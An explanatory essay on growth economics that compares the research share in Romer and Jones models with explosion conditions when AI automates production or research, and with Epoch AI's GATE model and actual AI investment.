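# Dividing resources between production and research in growth models of AI

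## How much of an economy's resources should go to research?

Economists attribute growth in output per person partly to how an economy divides its resources between production and research. Workers, machines and computers can make goods now, or they can do research, which yields ideas that make later production more efficient. More research means less output today but more later, so there is a best amount of research, and a market economy may do more or less than that. AI has made the question more important because the same AI systems may be able to do both production and research. The models that economists now apply to AI build on theory that Paul Romer and Charles Jones developed in the 1990s.

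### A model with one choice

The simplest version has a single resource, labor. Out of a workforce L, a fraction S does research and the rest, 1 − S, makes goods:

Y = A(1 − S)L

Y is output. A is the level of technology, which in this model equals the amount that each production worker makes. S is the research share. Technology improves at a rate that depends on how many people do research and on how far technology has already come:

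growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (SL)^λ

The constant θ sets the general productivity of research. The exponent λ, the returns to research effort, is the percentage by which technological progress speeds up when research input rises by 1%. If λ is one, twice the researchers make twice the progress; if it is lower, they partly get in each other's way. The exponent β measures idea difficulty, meaning how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With β = 3, a 1% advance in technology cuts the pace that a given research staff can keep up by about 3%. (Many papers use φ instead, which equals 1 − β.)

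A multiplies the output of every production worker at once because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. A machine or an hour of labor is rival, since one firm's use of it precludes another's. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrated the consequences with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. Adding a second factory and workforce doubles the firm's output without any new design work. If the firm had also put 20,000 hours into the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage capacity. Doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output, which economists call increasing returns. This rules out ordinary price-taking competition, because a firm that sold drives for what it costs to make one more would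 cover its wages and its factory but have nothing left to pay for the design. Inventors in Romer's model therefore hold patents and charge a markup.

### Does a larger research share raise growth for good?

In Romer's model β is zero. Every researcher can draw on the whole stock of existing designs and becomes more productive in proportion to it, so a research staff of constant size keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. (Romer measures that staff by its human capital, roughly its years of education, and sets λ to one.) A permanently larger research share then means permanently faster growth. Romer wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model", and defended the assumption by arguing that there was no sign in recent history of research opportunities running down. Constant growth also requires β to be exactly zero. If β is even slightly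 below zero, each advance speeds up the next and the growth rate keeps rising, which economists call explosive growth. In the equations, technology then reaches infinity at a finite date, and the growth is called hyperbolic.

If β = 0, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so it should have risen as the industrial countries hired more of them. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of those countries contradicts this prediction, and modified Romer's model to fit. In the modified version β is positive, so a constant research staff makes slower and slower percentage progress, and keeping the growth rate steady requires a growing staff.

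How fast it must grow follows from the second equation. On a balanced growth path, a path on which technology, output and capital each grow at a constant rate, the drag from A^(−β) has to cancel the push from (SL)^λ exactly. If the research share is constant and the workforce grows at rate n, technology must grow at

g = λn/β

In Jones's formula, long-run growth depends on population growth and two features of the research process, not on the research share. Moving people from factories to laboratories therefore changes the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year with a research share of 5%, and the share doubles to 10%, with λ = 1. Under Romer's assumption, growth doubles to 2% and stays there, and after a century output is about two and a half times what it would have been. Under Jones's assumption, with β = 3, growth also jumps to 2% but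 gradually returns to 1%. Technology ends up 26% higher, but output ends up only 19% higher because some workers have left production. Both results stem from the nonrivalry of ideas. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, observes that in idea-based models a change in population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

The disagreement is not entirely settled. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, point out that US productivity growth had shown no trend since the early 1950s, although the growth rate of research input had fallen threefold. In Jones's model, slower growth of research should eventually slow productivity growth. Ha and Howitt prefer "Schumpeterian" models, in which a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products and growth depends on the share of resources in research. Jones (2021), in *The Past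 and Future of Economic Growth*, explains the same decades differently. He argues that US growth ran above its long-run rate because education, the allocation of talent and the research share were all improving, and that such improvements have a limit. Evidence from single products seems to favor Jones, because spreading researchers over more products cannot explain falling research productivity within one product line. For example, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarizes a finding by Jones, Nick Bloom and others that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

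### The best division

To define "best", economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who picks the division that is best for everyone, and use that choice as a yardstick for markets. Suppose first that the planner cares only about the long-run level of consumption, and that β is positive. On a balanced growth path technology is proportional to S^(λ/β), so consumption is proportional to S^(λ/β) · (1 − S). This product is zero if nobody does research and zero if everybody does. It peaks where

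S/(1 − S) = λ/β

The optimal share of researchers rises with λ, the responsiveness of research, and falls with β, the rate at which research gets harder. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the share is 25%. These values match the estimate by Bloom, Jones and their co-authors that λ/β is about one third. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, because in that limit research raises growth permanently, and a perfectly patient planner would give up almost any amount of current consumption for that.

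Real people are not perfectly patient. Let r be the interest rate, the return they require for waiting, and G the growth rate of output. Now raise the number of researchers by 1% for one year. The workers come out of production, so output falls that year by S/(1 − S) percent. In return, technology is higher at the end of the year by λg percent, with g written as a decimal, and output rises in the same proportion. The benefit scales up with the economy at rate G. It also fades at rate βg, because the ideas found early leave later researchers with harder ones. Discounted at r, a gain of 1% that grows and fades in this way is worth 1/(r − G + βg) percent of a year's output. At the optimum cost equals benefit:

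S/(1 − S) = λg/(r − G + βg)

With g = 1%, r − G = 2% and the same λ and β as before, the right-hand side is 1/(2 + 3), or 0.2, and the research share is about 17%. Setting r equal to G brings back the 25% of the patient planner. The answer moves a good deal with the inputs, as these shares show (g is 1% throughout):

| | r − G = 0 | r − G = 2% | r − G = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 50% | 25% | 14% |
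| λ = 1, β = 3 | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| λ = 0.5, β = 3 | 14% | 9% | 6% |

Actual spending is well below nearly all of these. American research and development came to an estimated $993 billion, about 3.4% of GDP, in 2024, the latest year in *Ratio of U.S. R&D to GDP, by source of funds* from NCSES, the US federal agency for science statistics. The ratio grew by 22% between 1964 and 2024, mainly because businesses spent more, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026); the federal government's own R&D fell by half relative to GDP. NCSES cautions that the figures for 2023 and 2024 are not fully comparable with earlier years, but a change of method could not explain the gap between 3% and 17%.

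### What the simple model leaves out

Some of the gap is a matter of definition. R&D statistics count formal projects, while A in the model includes every idea that raises output. Jones gives Walmart's business methods and the creation of Uber as examples of ideas that a research subsidy would miss. Ideas also spread across borders, so American technology depends on research in other countries too. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the example also implies that sustaining 1% annual technology growth requires the research workforce to grow by 3% a year, which no rich country's population can supply for long.

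The model also leaves out capital. The usual way to add it is Y = A · K^α · L^(1 − α), where A is now total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined), K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is now production workers only. The capital exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% with A and L held fixed; economists often set it near one third. Capital makes ideas more valuable because a richer economy builds more machines. A 1% improvement in A raises output by 1% at once, and the total gain reaches 1/(1 − α) percent once capital has caught up, or 1.5% with α at one third.

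In Romer's model, a subsidy to physical capital does not change how skilled people are divided between research and manufacturing, because it raises the return to designing new machines and the return to skilled work in manufacturing equally. A lower interest rate does shift skilled people toward research, since the costs of research come now and the benefits later. Romer notes that whether the subsidy's two effects cancel exactly depends on the functional forms, so a capital subsidy could in practice increase or decrease research.

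The answer also depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs with an elasticity above one are gross substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Below one, they are gross complements, and the scarcer input limits output. The formula with the exponent α fixes the elasticity between capital and labor at one. Romer (1990), in *Capital, Labor, and Productivity*, showed that other values can change the answer about research. If firms need workers and managers in fixed proportions, while machines can replace both, a larger labor force slows technological progress because skilled people leave research to manage the extra workers.

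### Why markets miss the planner's choice

In a market economy, firms rather than a planner decide how much research to do. Each firm does research as long as its own profit justifies the cost, and that profit can be smaller or larger than the benefit to society.

Romer gives two reasons to expect too little research. First, a patent holder cannot charge each customer the most that customer would pay, so part of a design's value goes to buyers. In Romer's model, the inventor keeps only a fraction α of the net benefit, which is one third if the capital exponent is one third. Second, research creates knowledge spillovers. The inventor of a widget can stop others from selling widgets, but cannot stop the inventor of a "wodget" from learning from the patent application, so the price of a design reflects none of its usefulness to later researchers.

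Two other forces push research too high. The first is duplication. When λ is below one, an extra researcher partly repeats what others are doing, and the firm that hires this person ignores how much this slows its competitors' progress. The second is creative destruction, the replacement of old products by new ones. A slightly better drug can capture the entire market of the drug before it, so the new seller earns the whole profit while society gains only the improvement. Romer's model leaves out both forces, because it sets λ to one and rules out obsolescence by treating every new good as distinct from the existing ones. Its conclusion that markets do too little research therefore follows partly from these assumptions, and one needs data to know whether markets do too little or too much.

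### How large is the shortfall?

A much-cited estimate comes from Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*. In their thought experiment, society gives up one unit of consumption this year and spends it on R&D. Next year it cuts R&D by just enough to return the stock of ideas to its old path, and consumes the proceeds. The extra consumption next year, relative to the unit given up, is the social rate of return. Calculating it requires only the equations for producing goods and ideas. Jones and Williams did not have to model the market, because patents, monopoly pricing and taxes affect how much R&D an economy does but not what one more unit of it would yield.

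Earlier economists had estimated the return more crudely, by regressing productivity growth across industries on R&D spending as a share of sales. Those regressions ignore duplication, spillovers to future research and changes in the cost of finding ideas, and one might expect the omissions to ruin them. Jones and Williams show that the errors nearly cancel. On a balanced growth path

true social return = estimated return + (1 − λ)G

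so the regressions give an underestimate if anything, and the error is at most the growth rate of output. The estimated return itself equals λ times productivity growth divided by the R&D share, which means that it falls in proportion as the share rises. The best share is the one at which the true return has come down to the interest rate, and therefore

optimal share ÷ actual share = estimated return ÷ (r − (1 − λ)G)

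For the numerator they used 28 to 30%, near the low end of published estimates. Estimates that count only the benefits within an industry average about 28%, and those that also count the benefits to industries buying its products average nearly 100%. For the denominator they used 7%, the average real return on the stock market over the previous century, which is the largest value the denominator can take if r is 7%. Thirty divided by seven is a little over four, so they concluded that the United States should invest at least four times as much in R&D as it does. At that ratio, the optimum for 2024, when R&D was 3.4% of GDP, would be about 14% of GDP, near the simple model's 17%.

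The choice of 30% for the return looks sensible. At an R&D share of 3.4%, it means that R&D adds about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is plausible. A return of 100% would mean 3.4 points, far more than the US economy records. A bigger worry is that industries with rich technological opportunities probably both spend more on R&D and improve faster, which would inflate the return estimated by the regressions. Jones and Williams note that such studies often include controls for opportunity, and then assume that no bias remains. The studies also date from 1980 to 1995 and cover applied research by firms, whereas the 3.4% includes universities and government laboratories. Still, the finding that the economy spends too little on R&D is hard to overturn, because even the lowest estimate in their table, 17%, implies an optimum about 2.4 times actual spending.

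A sequel, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), did model the market, with all four distortions: uncaptured benefits, knowledge spillovers, duplication and creative destruction. The market again did too little research in nearly every case. According to Jones's summary, the exceptions came only when duplication was strong and the interest rate was also high. The planner's share given by the formula also falls under these conditions. With λ = 0.5 and r − G = 5%, the best share drops to 6%, and halving λ again lowers it to 3%, slightly less than the United States already spends.

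## Does growth rise more when AI automates production or research?

Automating production would raise growth more reliably, while the effect of automating research alone could range from an extra fraction of a percentage point to explosive growth. This is the main finding of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a survey of growth models. They count work as automated once capital (machines, robots, computers) becomes a gross substitute for labor. In today's economy, capital and labor are gross complements or close to it.

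### Machines that build machines

As long as production needs people, extra machines eventually run short of people to work with, and lasting growth has to come from better technology. Suppose instead that machines can do all production work. In the extreme case of perfect substitution, output is

Y = AK + BL

where B is the productivity of workers and A is, in effect, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The economy can now grow exponentially without any improvement in technology, because machines build more machines. If A also improves, growth accelerates.

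Natural resources restrain this process. Trammell and Korinek treat machines and labor as one combined input with exponent α, and give land and other resources the remaining 1 − α. Capital accumulates in line with output, so steady growth is

growth rate of output = g/(1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology. With α at one third, roughly its value today, technology growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 1.5%. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so automation could raise α to 95%, and the same 1% would then produce 20%. Steady growth rises more than tenfold.

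This assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce resources. If they cannot, scarcity will eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek think this is far off. The share of income going to resources is not noticeably rising, and sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

A more immediate problem is that the economy might approach the long-run rate of 20% very slowly. Suppose that capital is worth three years of output, a quarter of output goes into new capital, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by about 3% a year at first. If technology grows by 1% a year, the model implies that capital growth would take about 110 years to reach 12%. Automating production changes the economy quickly only if AI also makes machines much cheaper or more productive than today's capital.

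### Machines that do research

Now suppose that machines do the research but people are still essential for making goods. Output is proportional to AL, as in the model without capital. The capital stock grows with output, so it is proportional to AL too. Putting capital in the place of researchers gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) · (AL)^λ = A^(λ − β) · L^λ

Better technology now has two effects on research. It makes new ideas harder to find (the −β in the exponent), and it makes the economy richer, which pays for more research machines (the λ). If λ exceeds β, each advance speeds up the next and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, a constant population can sustain steady growth. If λ is smaller, steady growth still requires population growth, but technology grows at λn/(β − λ) instead of λn/β, where n is the population growth rate.

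With λ/β at one third, as Bloom, Jones and their co-authors estimate, this raises technology growth from a third of population growth to a half. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, a tiny gain compared with the production case.

However, growth would surge before it settled at that rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. Suppose that technology is growing by 1% a year, with λ = 1, β = 3 and a constant population, and that research input then rises tenfold. Technology growth jumps to 10%, falls to 5% after about five years and keeps falling. Technology eventually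 ends up about three times as high as it would have been without the increase. Trammell and Korinek point out that such a surge could also bring forward the machines that automate production, and then the acceleration would last.

### How large is λ/β?

Economists estimate λ/β by comparing the growth of technology with the growth of research input. For the economy as a whole, technology has grown about a third as fast as research input.

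This figure may be too low, because it assumes that the average researcher is as able today as in 1960. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. They infer ability from earnings. For example, people who leave research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than average. Correcting for the decline multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85 and raises λ/β to about three fifths. The correction is especially relevant to AI, because a company can expand by running more copies of its best model instead of hiring less able researchers.

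Estimates for computing are far higher. The number of researchers needed to double chip density has risen 18-fold, but density itself has risen about a millionfold over twenty doublings. In percentage terms, density has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, so λ/β is about 5. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly, so λ/β is above one.

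| Estimate | λ/β | Technology growth if AI automates research only | α above which automating both causes an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | half of population growth | 0.67 |
| Whole economy, corrected for ability | 3/5 | 1.5 times population growth | 0.40 |
| AI software | above 1 | explosive | any |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | explosive | any |

The last two rows describe an economy in which all research resembles research on software or chips, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Chipmakers may owe part of their progress to ideas from other industries, in which case 5 is too high. Research may also depend on information that only real economic activity generates. If so, a large population of AI researchers would run short of information until the rest of the economy grew.

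Growth also depends on whether software progress makes AI more capable or more efficient. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research, whereas greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), capability gains cannot sustain exponential growth on their own, because they leave the number of automated researchers fixed. Efficiency gains increase the number of researchers, as population growth does in Jones's model.

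Another challenge concerns the one-third estimate for the whole economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, discusses work by Fort and co-authors which suggests that researcher efficiency was not the bottleneck to growth. Ideas might then be easier to find than the estimate implies. But a large increase in new ideas might also raise productivity less, for example because they spread too slowly from the best firms to the rest.

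### Automating both

When machines do both jobs, better technology raises output, more output pays for more capital, and capital produces both goods and ideas. With a constant population, output is proportional to A · K^α. If capital stays in proportion to output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), and therefore

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1 − α) − β)

Growth is explosive if λ/(1 − α) exceeds β, or equivalently, if α exceeds 1 − λ/β. If λ/β is one third, α must be above two thirds, about twice its present value. If λ/β is three fifths, α must be above 0.4, only a little higher than today. If machines do all production work and natural resources keep their 5% share, λ/β needs to exceed only one twentieth. Every estimate in the table is well above that, so once AI automates production, whether growth explodes no longer depends on which estimate of λ/β is right.

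In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), α also stands for the share of production tasks that machines perform, so an explosion is possible before machines do everything. But this requires the elasticity of substitution between tasks to be exactly one. If tasks are gross complements, the tasks that AI cannot do or improve hold back all the others. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth, as one would expect if tasks are complements. The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between different fields of research.

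### When does the research share matter?

The research share S appears in none of these conditions. The models take it as given, and a constant share multiplies research input by a constant, which does not affect the exponents. An earlier and longer version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they updated in 2023, contains a model that shows what S does affect. In the notation used here, it is

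Y = A · ((1 − S)K)^α

yearly increase in K = i · Y

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (SK)^λ

S is now the research share of capital, i is the fraction of output that the economy invests, and the population is constant.

If λ/(1 − α) is below β, growth fades whatever the share is, and S changes only the level of output. If λ/(1 − α) is above β, growth explodes as long as both activities get some capital, and S changes when the explosion happens. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year now and its growth rate rises in proportion to the square root of A. In the equations, A becomes infinite after 100 years. Extra research that doubled the initial growth rate would cut this to 50 years.

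S changes the long-run growth rate only in the knife-edge case, where λ/(1 − α) equals β exactly. One can calculate the effect from the three equations. Write X for A/K^(1 − α). Dividing the second equation by K shows that capital grows at the rate i · (1 − S)^α · X. This rate is constant only if X is constant, which requires technology to grow at 1 − α times the growth rate of capital. In the knife-edge case, the third equation becomes

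growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · X^(−λ/(1 − α))

Eliminating X leaves

growth rate of output ∝ [S^(1 − α) · (1 − S)^α]^(λ/(1 + λ − α))

With the investment rate fixed, growth is fastest when the share of capital doing research, S, equals 1 − α. The more productive capital is at making goods, and therefore at adding to the capital stock, the smaller the share that should do research. The formula printed in the paper seems to lack a factor of (1 − S)^α, without which growth would be fastest when no capital made goods.

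The values λ = 1, β = 3 and α = 2/3 happen to lie on the knife edge, and growth is then fastest when a third of capital goes to research. The peak is broad, so a share of 10% still gives 86% of the maximum growth rate, and 3.4%, the share of American GDP that goes to R&D, gives 68%.

If people care even a little more about the present than about the distant future, welfare is highest with a research share below 1 − α, the share that maximizes growth. Reducing the share slightly from that level barely slows growth but raises output immediately. For the same reason, the planner in the economy without AI chose a smaller research share than a perfectly patient planner would.

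### Limits on automated research

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from growth data, but not λ itself. A ratio of one third fits λ = 1 and β = 3, but it also fits λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast if λ = 1, but only 26% faster if λ = 0.1. The size of any surge from AI researchers therefore depends on how well research can be split among many researchers working at once.

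Even a low λ may be too optimistic, because it still implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. Trammell, now head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, proposes that useful research input is the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available, and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. The tools, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, include accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. There are three possible outcomes:

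- If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

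Adding chips can speed up AI research only so far, because training runs and experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly, but Trammell expects this to raise the limit once, not remove it. If he is right, a λ/β above one for software no longer guarantees an explosion, though a value below one still rules out an explosion from software alone. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

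A second limit comes from incentives. Aghion and colleagues model innovation in two stages: a new general technology arrives, and then human researchers design a product that uses it. AI speeds up only the first stage. Each product then becomes obsolete sooner, which makes designing one less profitable, so firms hire fewer researchers and growth can fall. They conclude that growth tends to zero as the first stage becomes instantaneous. However, their equations seem to imply that some research and growth remain, because the second stage still takes time, during which the owner of the previous product keeps earning profits. The model then becomes an ordinary one-stage model of creative destruction. In either case, the problem disappears if AI can do the second stage too, as they acknowledge.

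In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), growth settles at a steady rate instead of exploding, even though AI does all essential work in both production and science. Computing power grows at a constant rate, technology grows at 1/β times that rate, and output grows at the sum of the two. If computing power grows by 30% a year and β = 3, output grows by 40%. Growth doesn't explode because the model takes the growth rate of computing power as given, so neither higher output nor better technology can raise it. Trammell and Korinek let capital grow with output, which makes an explosion possible. Restrepo's result therefore depends on its assumption about computing power and doesn't show that automating research cannot cause explosive growth.

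In the model, 30 percentage points of the 40% growth come from more computing power to make goods, and 10 come from better technology. Science would contribute more than production only if β were below one. Any constant split that gives some computing power to both uses leads to the same long-run growth rate, so the best split depends on welfare rather than long-run growth. If people value a given percentage gain in consumption equally at every income, Restrepo's formula assigns 25% of computing power to science when they do not discount the future, and 20% when they discount it by 10% a year.

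## How would an optimizing economy divide its AI investment and compute?

The explosion conditions take the research share as given. Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), released in March 2025 and described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), instead has a social planner make two main choices every year. The planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, research on chips and research on AI software. It also divides computing power between training compute, which creates AI models, and inference compute, which runs them. The planner seeks the path that gives a typical household the most well-being over time.

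### How investment becomes automated work

Investment buys chips and also improves chips and software. Let Q be the number of operations per year that the world's AI chips can perform, and E the efficiency of AI software relative to the start of 2025. Effective compute is

C = Q · E

Software efficiency and the amount of computation that a dollar of new chips buys both follow Jones's equation for technology, with spending in place of researchers. Software progress immediately improves all existing chips, but hardware progress improves only new ones. Both kinds of progress slow as they approach a ceiling.

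The planner then trains models. Let M be the effective compute that has gone into the largest model, and D the amount that goes to training in a given year:

yearly increase in M = D

inference compute = C − D

The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of M. At the default settings, it stays at 10% until M reaches about 10^30.5 operations, then rises to 100% at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in that range adds about 15 percentage points. The largest model at the start of 2025 had taken about 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Running a model for longer can make up for some missing training, but only within limits. Using 100,000 times as much inference compute replaces about a 300-fold increase in training compute.

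Inference compute runs "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. A worker for the easiest task needs 10^15 operations a year and one for the hardest needs 10^24, which would take about $1 million worth of chips at the prices and software efficiency of 2025. Output is

Y = A · K^α · N^(1 − α)

where N combines the human and digital labor in all tasks. The planner can invest part of the added output in chips and research, which closes the loop. Total factor productivity, A, stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding labor.

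| Default setting | Value |
|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion a year |
| Capital exponent α | 0.35 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.6 |
| λ for spending on chip and software research | 0.14 |
| β for chips | 0.08 |
| β for software | 0.32 |
| Share of chips that wear out each year | 30% |
| Discount rate on future well-being | 5% a year |

The low λ means that doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. It also makes λ/β about 1.8 for chips and 0.44 for software, much lower than the previous section's estimates for those fields. Those estimates measure research input mainly by the number of researchers, whereas *GATE* starts from spending and assumes that a 1% rise in it increases research labor by 0.35%, which lowers λ in proportion.

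### Training as research, inference as production

Training corresponds to research because a trained model, like an idea, is nonrival. Inference corresponds to production because every task uses up computing time. The planner therefore faces the same trade-off as in the simple one-resource model, with compute in place of labor.

The training share mostly affects when automation happens. If compute grows exponentially, cutting the share from 50% to 5% makes the largest model about ten times smaller at any given date. This delays automation by the time effective compute takes to grow tenfold, which is about 17 months if chips triple each year and software improves by 70% a year.

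Once the largest model has been trained with 10^36.5 operations, the optimal choice is to put all compute into production and none into training, although spending on better chips and software can continue. In the equations, training extends the range of tasks that AI can do and reduces the inference needed for hard tasks. A model with a tenth of the training that a task calls for needs 100 times as much inference to do it. With heavy use of inference, AI can already do every task when the largest model has been trained with about 10^34 operations. Training beyond that point still reduces the inference needed for the hardest tasks, but this benefit runs out at 10^36.5 operations.

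This result assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that once a model is good enough for a task, improving it further doesn't help with that task. If people kept inventing tasks that required more capable models, some training would always be worthwhile.

### Why growth rises before automation is complete

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50 to 70% of them. They had expected complementarity between tasks to hold growth back more.

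The production function shows why it does not. Suppose digital workers make a fraction f of tasks practically free, and people move to the remaining tasks. N is then (1 − f)^(−2.5) times as large as without AI, which is 2.5 times when f is 30%, 5.8 times at 50% and 21 times at 70%. Output rises in the same proportion once capital has caught up. If automation went from 30% to 70% of tasks over a decade, output would increase almost ninefold, or about 24% a year. If people could not change tasks, it would increase less than fourfold, or about 14% a year.

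Rapid automation therefore produces growth near 30% even when tasks are gross complements. But the speed of automation comes largely from assumptions. GATE assumes that enough compute can automate any task and that AI can do physical work without robots. The 10^36.5 threshold comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and *GATE* gives a plausible range of 10^33 to 10^41. In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

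Other omissions make the model's results too conservative. The model holds A constant, so it excludes AI's effect on research outside chips and software. Epoch AI's researchers left this effect out partly because it would often make growth hyperbolic, and a planner cannot easily compare paths on which future consumption is unbounded.

### Should the world have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025?

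Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the GATE model, reported that the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, and called this unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

They explain the figure by the value of the work to be automated. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, having it six months earlier is worth $25 trillion, before discounting. However, this argument fits an investor better than a planner, because an investor can profit by taking over work that people do now, even if total output stays the same. A planner values only the extra output, not the transfer of income from workers to the owners of AI. The planner in GATE invests so much because the model predicts an enormous amount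 of extra output.

The planner must invest so heavily because of the expected benefits, since the model makes it very expensive to add chips quickly. By the formula and default values in *GATE*, adding as many chips in a year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price, and adding twice as many costs 39 times the normal price. If all of the $25 trillion went to chips, it would buy only about $54 billion worth at normal prices. Real supply has been much more flexible than the model assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

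Potlogea and Ho tried adding other frictions, first an "R&D wedge" that represents companies' failure to capture all the benefits of their research. It barely changed investment in 2025. This is weak evidence that such spillovers are unimportant, partly because the wedge doesn't apply to spending on chips. Also, if the wedge works as the parameter table describes, by dividing research spending by ten, then with λ at 0.14 it makes research look only 28% less productive to the planner. Research would look 90% less productive to a company that captured a tenth of the benefits.

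Uncertainty matters more. When the planner also sees a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, investment falls from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still roughly $16 trillion. With both frictions, and with workers unable to change tasks, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and still passes 30% around full automation. Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why actual investment is so much lower. They mention possible regulation, punitive taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work, and add that investors may see flaws in the model. This last possibility deserves a lot of weight, since the same model predicted 23% growth within two years.

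### Objections from an outside reviewer

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who admired the model and recommended publication. His most important criticism is that the model uses a single fixed number for how well AI and people complement each other. AI that now helps experienced workers might later supervise or replace them, and Golub suspects that many of the model's predictions would change if this number could vary. He also objects to treating digital workers as a stock that the economy accumulates. He thinks the economy accumulates algorithms and chips, and that a digital worker is only a program someone runs when needed.

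Golub thought the paper didn't sufficiently explain the trade-off between training and inference. In its equations, a larger model is cheaper to use on a hard task, yet developers usually charge the most per word for their largest models. Both can be true if the larger model needs far fewer words, but the paper should show this. Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies. He pointed out that research may not be too low, because developers also ignore the risks that AI imposes on others.

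Epoch AI's researchers address some of these points in the technical paper. They call labor accumulation a metaphor, which they chose for simplicity and to stress that AI might eventually replace all human labor. They acknowledge that complementarity will probably change over time, and leave both this and competition between companies to later versions. These answers are reasonable for a first model but do not make the $25 trillion figure more credible. Epoch AI also warns users that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative patterns.

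### What actual investment implies

Actual investment is growing fast but remains far below what the planner would choose. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $381 billion in 2025 and was forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 (Wachter and Wachter 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers would approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. GATE's default planner would spend about 25 times as much.

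Wachter and Wachter infer expected growth from investment. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, and calculate how productive AI must become to justify the companies' investment plans through 2027. They find that the AI sector's productivity must rise 2.7-fold, which would add 5 percentage points to GDP in total by 2030. Further jumps of the same size, to which they assign a 50% chance in each of two years, could raise the gain to as much as 58 points.

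Companies therefore invest as if AI will add about one percentage point a year to growth, with some chance of much more. Their investment is evidence of what they expect, and they could be wrong. Some of their profits may also come from winning each other's customers, in which case the same investment would imply less growth for the economy. Still, they are risking their own money, and nothing in their behavior suggests they expect growth above 20% in the next few years.

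The gap would close within five years if investment kept doubling annually. But Epoch AI notes that AI investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies investing the most, and that it could keep growing this fast only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

### When fields of research help each other

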